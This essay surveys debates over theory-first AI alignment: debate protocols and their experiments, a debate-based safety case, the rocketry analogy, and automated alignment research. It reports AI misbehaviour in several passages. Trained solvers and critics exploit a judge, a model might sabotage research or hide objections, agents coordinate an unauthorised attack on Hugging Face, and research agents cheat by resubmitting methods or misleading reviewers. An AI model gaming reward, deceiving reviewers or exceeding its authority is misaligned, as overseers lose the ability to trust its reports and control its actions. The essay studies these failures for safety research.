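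Li, Xun and colleagues simplified the method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Bob either wins by showing that Alice's split is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, but most do not, then at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, and picking one of the 66 at random catches her about a quarter of the time. If the debate goes five levels deep, with similar odds at each, Bob catches her about once in 1,000 debates. About 3,000 debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of catching her at least once, whereas expanding every branch would mean checking 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, subclaims.

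The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 one held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning it can get answers but can't examine how they were reached. They conclude that further progress requires a different model of the judge.

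Theorists have mostly assumed that the judge is reliable but has limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for example, studies how few bits of a transcript a judge can read and still decide correctly. In experiments, the bigger problem has been judges who decide wrongly.

### Language models as debaters

Many early experiments used questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The usual baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate could beat consultancy in this setting, but by less when judges could see the story. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found gains from debate when the text was hidden, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker gains on problems that the judge could see in full. Some of the benefit may therefore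 have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

Later studies tested whether debate could change people's minds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 became 6.9 per cent more accurate after a debate and 1.3 per cent less accurate after consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments, and the researchers ran similar tests with AI judges.

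| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

People who had read a debate did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The starting figures are low because about half the judges began, by design, with a false belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent, but their statistical test gives no evidence that this rise was more than chance.

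Elasky and colleagues showed judges programming problems and visual puzzles, each with a proposed answer. In debate, a critic said whether it agreed with the answer, while in consultancy the proposer defended its answer alone. They scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

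In the experiments, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, since a single critique gave most of the benefit. In the theorems, a limited judge can settle enormous questions because the debaters narrow them down over many rounds. The experimental results are better evidence for getting a second opinion than for narrowing a question through repeated debate.

None of these studies trained the debaters, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, did, using mathematics problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and a smaller model, whose weights stayed fixed, was the judge. The solver's reward was the fraction of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured it, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction. For comparison, the researchers also trained one solver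 without a critic and another whose reward was based on the correct answers.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent with the correct answers. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critique in an extra round made up for this.

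The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless designers add restrictions like this. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

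### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for the UK AI Security Institute. They imagine a company whose AI does research on AI and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a report, and then the company resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

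1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play this way make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate theorems mainly support the claim about mistakes. To use them, the company would have to measure how many real research questions have stable arguments. It would also need evidence that people judge the final, simplified questions reliably, since training could teach a debater to exploit any error the judges make consistently.

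Showing that the debaters have reached their best strategies is a separate problem. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy, such as raising a good objection that it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One test they suggest is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the earlier training didn't miss a strong reply. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

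*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises such work more generally. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because the sketch sets out the training and the continuing checks in advance, but it concentrates on one hazard.

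### What nobody has tested yet

The early history of debate follows a cycle of ideal result, observed failure and revised ideal. The physics debates showed that the assumption of debaters with unlimited computing power mattered, and theorists removed it. Astronomers had also learned from departures from an ideal orbit, but debate theorists could change the rules of the game they were studying.

The revised theorems have not yet had a test like the one that exposed the original's weakness. The 2026 experiments used a few free-form speeches or a single critique, without assigning probabilities to subclaims or repeatedly splitting claims. Such short exchanges leave little room for an obfuscated argument, so the experiments' successes don't show that the new protocols prevent one. Most of the failures they found came from the judge, which the main theorems still assume answers correctly or, at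 worst, makes random errors. Theorists have begun to study systematic errors by the judge too, and Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

The theorems are also meant for debaters far more capable than their judge. Experimenters need questions with known answers to score a debate, and in Kenton and colleagues' experiment the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone. Because the answers were known, an observer could see accuracy fall and tell that the solver was exploiting the judge. On questions that no person can answer, the reward would still rise, but nobody could check whether accuracy was falling.

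## Does the history of rocketry support theory-first work on AI alignment?

The comparison between alignment and rocketry comes from *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2018. Its characters live in a world with aeroplanes and weather balloons but no calculus or theory of gravity. Alfonso, who thinks the Sun circles the Earth, expects engineers to reach the Moon in "spaceplanes" with good stabilising fins. Beth works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. She worries that someone who points a rocket at the Moon and launches it will miss.

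Beth's colleagues are trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly spherical, airless Earth for ever. This is Newton's cannonball, and it represents MIRI's work on tiling agents. Her colleagues also study how to add up large numbers of tiny arrows, which is calculus under another name. Alfonso can't see what this has to do with the Moon, since nobody will fire a spaceplane from a cannon. Beth answers that she chose cannonballs because her world already has good mathematics for them. Her colleagues can't even prove that a rocket with changing thrust in realistic air won't fly round the Earth in a square.

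Her argument has four steps:

1. People are confused about basics. Nobody can sketch a path to the Moon, or explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun.
2. Idealised problems should therefore come next. Anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The problem is also precise enough for people to find each other's mistakes.
3. An idea that is not solid in principle will fail in practice. Beth gives a merely plausible plan almost no chance of reaching the Moon. If a plan looks certain to work in good conditions, she gives it perhaps 85 per cent at best.
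4. AI alignment is in the same state as rocketry in the story.

Nobody in the dialogue mentions AI, so readers have to make the comparison themselves.

### Would Alfonso's rocket miss?

Suppose the Moon is directly above a launch site on the equator, and Alfonso fires his rocket straight at it at escape speed, 11.2 km/s. The rocket takes about two days to cover the distance, and by then the Moon has moved 27 degrees along its orbit, or about 180,000 km. If Alfonso instead aimed at where the Moon will be, he would still miss the Moon, which is about 3,500 km across, by about 28,000 km, because the Earth's rotation was carrying the launch site sideways at nearly 0.5 km/s when the rocket left.

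So Beth is right about the aim, but she underrates Alfonso's plan to steer along the way. Fins do nothing in a vacuum, as she suspects, but a rocket motor works there. Nine hours after launch, a sideways push of about 0.2 km/s would correct the 28,000 km error. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, this would use about 7 per cent of the rocket's mass as fuel. Correcting the larger error would take a push of about 1.1 km/s and use nearly a third of the mass. Alfonso would still need to know which way to push and for how long. He could learn that from orbital theory or, at much greater expense, from rockets that had missed.

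The first real attempts mostly failed for other reasons. The Soviet Union hit the Moon in September 1959 with the sixth rocket it aimed there. Vibration destroyed the first two, and two more failed on the way up. Another passed about 6,000 km from the Moon because its engine shut down at the wrong moment. The engineers understood orbits well. Beth's 85 per cent applies only in the best conditions, and most of the difficulty lay in creating those conditions.

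### Must an idea be solid in principle?

Engineers can make a machine work without a rigorous theory of why it should. Newcomen's steam engine worked more than a century before Carnot's theory. The F-1's engineers made it stable through full-scale tests, without ever learning to predict from theory whether an injector would work. Both are counterexamples to Beth's claim, taken as a general rule about engineering, that unless people can reason rigorously about why a rocket should work in principle, it "definitely won't work in real life."

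Beth can reply that her field is unusually hard, and that engine builders could fail and try again. Her rule then depends on whether anyone gets a second try, which the dialogue doesn't discuss. One reader complained about this and wrote the missing exchange, in which Alfonso points out that early aeroplanes often crashed and that engineers learned from the wrecks. Beth answers that the first powerful rocket to miss the Moon will destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun.

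Defenders of the dialogue replied that Yudkowsky only wanted to describe a kind of research, and that he and others had argued elsewhere that AI might allow no second try. If that argument is right, it weakens rocketry as a precedent, because no rocket builder ever worked under that condition. Having only one try may be a good reason to want theory first, but rocketry can't show that theory would be enough.

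Another reader pointed out that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt. By then, NASA had rehearsed nearly all of the mission. It had landed five robotic probes, and the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 km of the surface. AI developers could similarly rehearse by studying weaker systems behind strong safeguards. Sceptics reply that a rocket's parts keep the same jobs throughout the flight, so engineers can test them separately, whereas an AI that improves itself may change in ways that earlier tests didn't cover. Finding out how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones would require experiments as well as theorems.

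### Fuels, metals and other missing pieces

Beth accepts that rockets have other problems, but she thinks finding a trajectory will probably take the most total time and is therefore the most urgent. One alignment researcher tested this by extending the analogy to everything else a Moon flight needs, and asking what someone determined to get there should have worked on at different dates. In 1400 nearly everything was missing, including organised science. In 1800 Newton's mechanics was available, but people could at best have said vaguely which advances in chemistry and metals would help. By 1930 most of the basic science existed, but rocketry had barely begun.

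Much of the necessary work came from people who weren't thinking about the Moon. James Dewar first liquefied hydrogen in 1898, while studying low temperatures, and five years later Tsiolkovsky proposed it as a rocket fuel. The researcher concluded that it would have been a mistake either to scold such chemists for not working on space travel or to stop all theoretical work on orbits.

Beth could agree with both points and still say that trajectories are the slowest part. In our world, 78 years passed between Kepler's first two laws of planetary motion and Newton's *Principia*. But after Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, a few people worked out most of the basic theory of spaceflight in about two decades, while the engines took until the 1960s. So which part takes longest depends on when one starts counting. To use this history as a guide, an alignment researcher would need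 to know whether the field is closer to where the theory of spaceflight was in 1600 or in 1903.

Yudkowsky has also used rockets to argue for pessimism. He said that people building their first rocket will certainly be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel. Critics answered that people often foresee a problem, such as the heat of re-entry, and overlook its solution. Rocketry has had both bad and good surprises. Tsiolkovsky overestimated the exhaust speed of hydrogen engines, so reaching orbit took more fuel than he had calculated. Goddard's nozzle worked better than he had assumed, and blunt capsules made the heat of re-entry easier to survive.

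The history of rocketry supports doing the ideal calculation early, because it took little effort and ruled out hopeless plans. It gives no reason to make the engine builders wait, and Beth doesn't ask for that.

### Theories that nobody remembers

Most unsuccessful theories are forgotten, so a list of famous successes makes theory look more reliable than it is. A critic raised this selection effect in the discussion of *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, a 2025 post by Alex Altair, who does theoretical alignment research. The critic wrote that people hear about the abstract mathematics that later proved useful, but that the vast majority of abstract mathematics will never be useful. Another participant replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that researchers drop a theory when an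 experiment contradicts it, but a theorist who never tests anything may never find out which ideas to drop.

In 1867 William Thomson, who had helped to repair Carnot's theory of heat, proposed a now-forgotten theory that atoms are rings of swirling motion in an ideal fluid. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that such rings would last for ever if the fluid had no viscosity, which would explain why atoms don't wear out. Some of Britain's best mathematical physicists worked on the idea for about twenty years. Peter Guthrie Tait began to list the possible knots in the rings, hoping to match them to the chemical elements. The problem was idealised, precise and open to correction, as Beth recommends. Mathematicians went on studying the knots, but atoms turned out to be nothing like Thomson's rings.

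Galileo, Newton, Carnot and Shannon are well known because their ideal cases worked. A fair estimate of how often the method succeeds would also count unsuccessful theories, such as the vortex theory of the atom, and projects that failed too early for anyone to write about them.

### A story with the answer built in

Readers side with Beth because they can recognise calculus and Newton's gravity in her colleagues' odd little problems, so they know that the research will succeed. Yudkowsky wrote the story so that the missing theory exists, but he and his critics disagree about whether a comparable theory of agents exists. Alfonso is also an easy opponent, because he never suggests launching small rockets to see where they go.

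Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the critic quoted, once discussed a similar story, in which some people assume that the planets follow a simple mathematical rule. They wrongly try circles, but their successors eventually find the right rule. A rival group thinks nature is too messy for such rules and gets nowhere. Ngo replied that the first group's approach suits planets because their motion is fairly easy to formalise and nobody can experiment on them. Sociologists who study happiness, or investors who study start-ups, might learn more by trying things. Seven years after coining the term "rationality realism" for the view he was criticising, Ngo wrote under Altair's post that he had changed his position "dramatically". He now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

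Rocketry also differs from alignment in that someone who knows how objects move in space knows what to adjust, namely the direction, timing and size of each burn. A theory of how an ideal agent reasons might not show anyone how to give a real agent the right goal. MIRI also studied goals, including how to build an agent that lets people correct it, but found no solution.

The dialogue's defenders say that an analogy only has to fit the point it is used to make. Yudkowsky used rockets to explain what he means by confusion, and MIRI's evidence that people are confused about AI comes from problems such as the diamond-making machine. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the rocket analogy clarifies the argument without adding evidence for it.

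### Does a theorist of agents need experiments?

Altair thinks his work differs from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. Mathematicians may explore any axioms they like, whereas Altair wants to understand something real. But he works by reading, thinking and trying to prove theorems. When people ask which experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't built a prototype.

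He gives two reasons. The first is that powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks current models don't display what he is trying to understand. The second is that he thinks researchers already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work. They still need to understand what follows from those laws. Chemistry was different, because nobody could have worked out the laws of matter from everyday observation.

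The critic, a self-described outsider, answered that Altair already has two kinds of test case. Humans are intelligent and behave like agents some of the time, and anyone can easily question existing AI models. If a theory of agency applies to neither, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first powerful AI. The critic added that only observation could settle how far the systems people want to align behave like agents. Another commenter compared the field with string theory, whose subject mostly can't be studied by experiment.

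A defender listed concepts that people first reached by thinking, including Einstein's analysis of what it means for two events to happen at the same time, Schrödinger's prediction that genes are a crystal without a repeating pattern, and several of Galileo's ideas. The critic said that scientists kept these ideas because experiments later supported them. Both points are fair, because people can find the right concept before the decisive experiment but can't always tell that it is right. Galileo, for example, reasoned well about bodies falling in a vacuum but badly about lead and oak balls falling through air.

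Altair then narrowed his claim. By "experiments" he had meant things like training a neural network. He constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and he plans to apply it once it yields strong claims. After more than three years he had no such theory, and he thought he might need a few more. He and the critic therefore agree that the theory must eventually be tested, but they disagree about how long a theorist can safely work without tests.

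One commenter had predicted that language models would, without special training, be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs, and he reported that they apparently are. Together with Bloem's experiment, this is some evidence that real networks resemble Solomonoff's ideal predictor. But this evidence is about prediction, and alignment theorists mainly want to know about goals.

### What Turing and the nuclear physicists were doing

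Some of the history in the post is wrong. Altair wrote that Turing worked out the theory of computation "so that we could actually build better computers", and that he had considerable experience with computers. Turing's 1936 paper answered Hilbert's question about logic, and it used "computer" to mean a person calculating on paper. Turing began designing an electronic computer nine years later. A commenter made the same correction from memory of Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, and Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of the claim. Turing did analyse an ideal machine without experiments and get results that held for real ones, but he didn't choose the ideal problem because he needed to solve a practical one.

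Altair also says that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try, but they had taken many measurements beforehand. Enrico Fermi's group built a series of smaller piles of graphite and uranium before the one that sustained a chain reaction in December 1942. In 1944, physicists measured how often plutonium from a reactor splits by itself and found that their planned plutonium bomb would go off too early and fizzle, so they had to switch to a different design.

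In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that contained a form of lithium they expected to contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Their calculation had left out an important reaction, and they found out only when the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force and spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands. This supports Yudkowsky's fear of first attempts, but it also shows that a well-developed theory doesn't make them safe.

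### Newton, coffee and the plague

In 2026 another writer argued that the comparison with rockets makes theorists look unreasonable. The writer imagines an asteroid heading for England in 1666. Some scholars study cannonballs and falling stones, while a man called Isaac wants a general theory of "throwability". The writer sees no conflict between the two groups. A mathematician could write down infinitely many sets of laws of motion, and only observing how matter behaves can show which set is true, so more data about cannonballs can only help Isaac.

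The writer therefore suggests a different story, in which Isaac thinks about "fluxions", Newton's word for rates of change. He has noticed something similar in cooling coffee and swinging pendulums, and fears that some fluxions will be dangerous for England. Other people start a profitable business studying coffee. Isaac won't join them, because coffee may be a small and unusual part of the subject, and the economy and people's beliefs may be fluxions too. He expects to make no progress, but thinks progress on coffee would probably be irrelevant. His idea may lead to differential equations or to nothing at all. Either way, the writer says, telling him to keep his theory closer to coffee is meaningless.

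A real cup of coffee shows how far this is right. Suppose the coffee cools at a rate proportional to how much hotter it is than the room:

dT/dt = −k(T − T_room), so T = T_room + (T₀ − T_room)e^(−kt)

Here T is the coffee's temperature after time t, T₀ is its starting temperature and k is a constant that depends on the cup. If the coffee cools from 80 °C to 50 °C in 20 minutes in a room at 20 °C, it will be at 35 °C after 40 minutes. Newton didn't need to study cooling to invent the mathematics that connects these two formulas. He had it by 1666, and published his rule of cooling only in 1701, after measuring hot iron. But nobody can use calculus alone to find k or to show that this is the right equation. A pendulum follows a different equation, and in 1817 Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit showed that Newton's rule fails for very hot bodies.

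The fictional Isaac fears a danger like the plague that sent Newton home from Cambridge in 1665. Differential equations describe epidemics well, but William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the standard ones only in 1927, and compared them with plague deaths in Bombay. Isaac would have needed calculus and then data about plague to predict an outbreak in England, and data about coffee would not have helped. The disagreement over experiments on current AI models is largely about whether those models are similar enough to the AI systems people fear for the data to be useful.

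### Agents that exceeded their authority

Altair's remark that current models don't display the phenomenon is now harder to defend. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Researchers who favour experiments can now study agents that act together outside their authorised scope, without waiting for a theory of ideal agents.

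A theorist can reply that observing a behaviour doesn't explain it. According to the news site The Decoder, METR, the organisation that ran the investigation, has called for independent researchers to look for root causes. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. This resembles Beth's position, because people can see the failure but can't yet explain it. But METR wants researchers to study training records and the agents' reasoning, whereas Beth would start with a simpler problem on a blackboard.

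The incident also gives some evidence about second tries. The attack did not end in catastrophe, so people had a chance to learn from it. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

### Automated researchers and known failures

Researchers have also shown that AI systems can reduce some alignment failures without a general theory of agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each failure, five agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a smaller model, and tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the results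 on three to five standard tests.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to score well. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

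For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

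In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

People who favour experiments can cite this as a counterexample to Beth's rule, because many of the methods worked even though none had a rigorous argument behind it. It also suggests a division of labour in which people decide what to measure and machines search for a remedy. A theorist would point out that someone had to recognise and measure each failure before the search began. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such agents have nothing to work on when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that their results may not extend to research that people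 find hard to judge. They did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. If a more determined agent falsified its results, people could not rely on the benchmark to show that a failure had been fixed.

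### Theorems in bulk

MIRI moved away from theory largely because its leaders expected powerful AI to arrive before the theory was ready. AI systems that prove theorems quickly could change that judgment. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Willison (2026) quotes an account of what the mathematician Terence Tao calls "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts of a problem and machines do most of the technical work.

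The manuscripts still need checking. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who wants people to treat OpenAI's claims about how the model worked as unverified until others can reproduce them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42 per cent of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

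If proofs become much easier to produce, theorists could finish work faster that used to take years. A small team could state a conjecture about ideal agents and learn the same day whether it holds. Critics can reply that a shortage of proofs was never the main problem, because a computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that a trained network satisfies them. The theorems about AI debate, for instance, are useful only if real questions have stable arguments, and researchers have to study real questions to find out whether they do.

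Altair describes the difficulty similarly, saying that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to study. A machine that proves theorems in bulk could help them discard unproductive definitions, but it could also produce hundreds of correct theorems about the wrong kind of agent.
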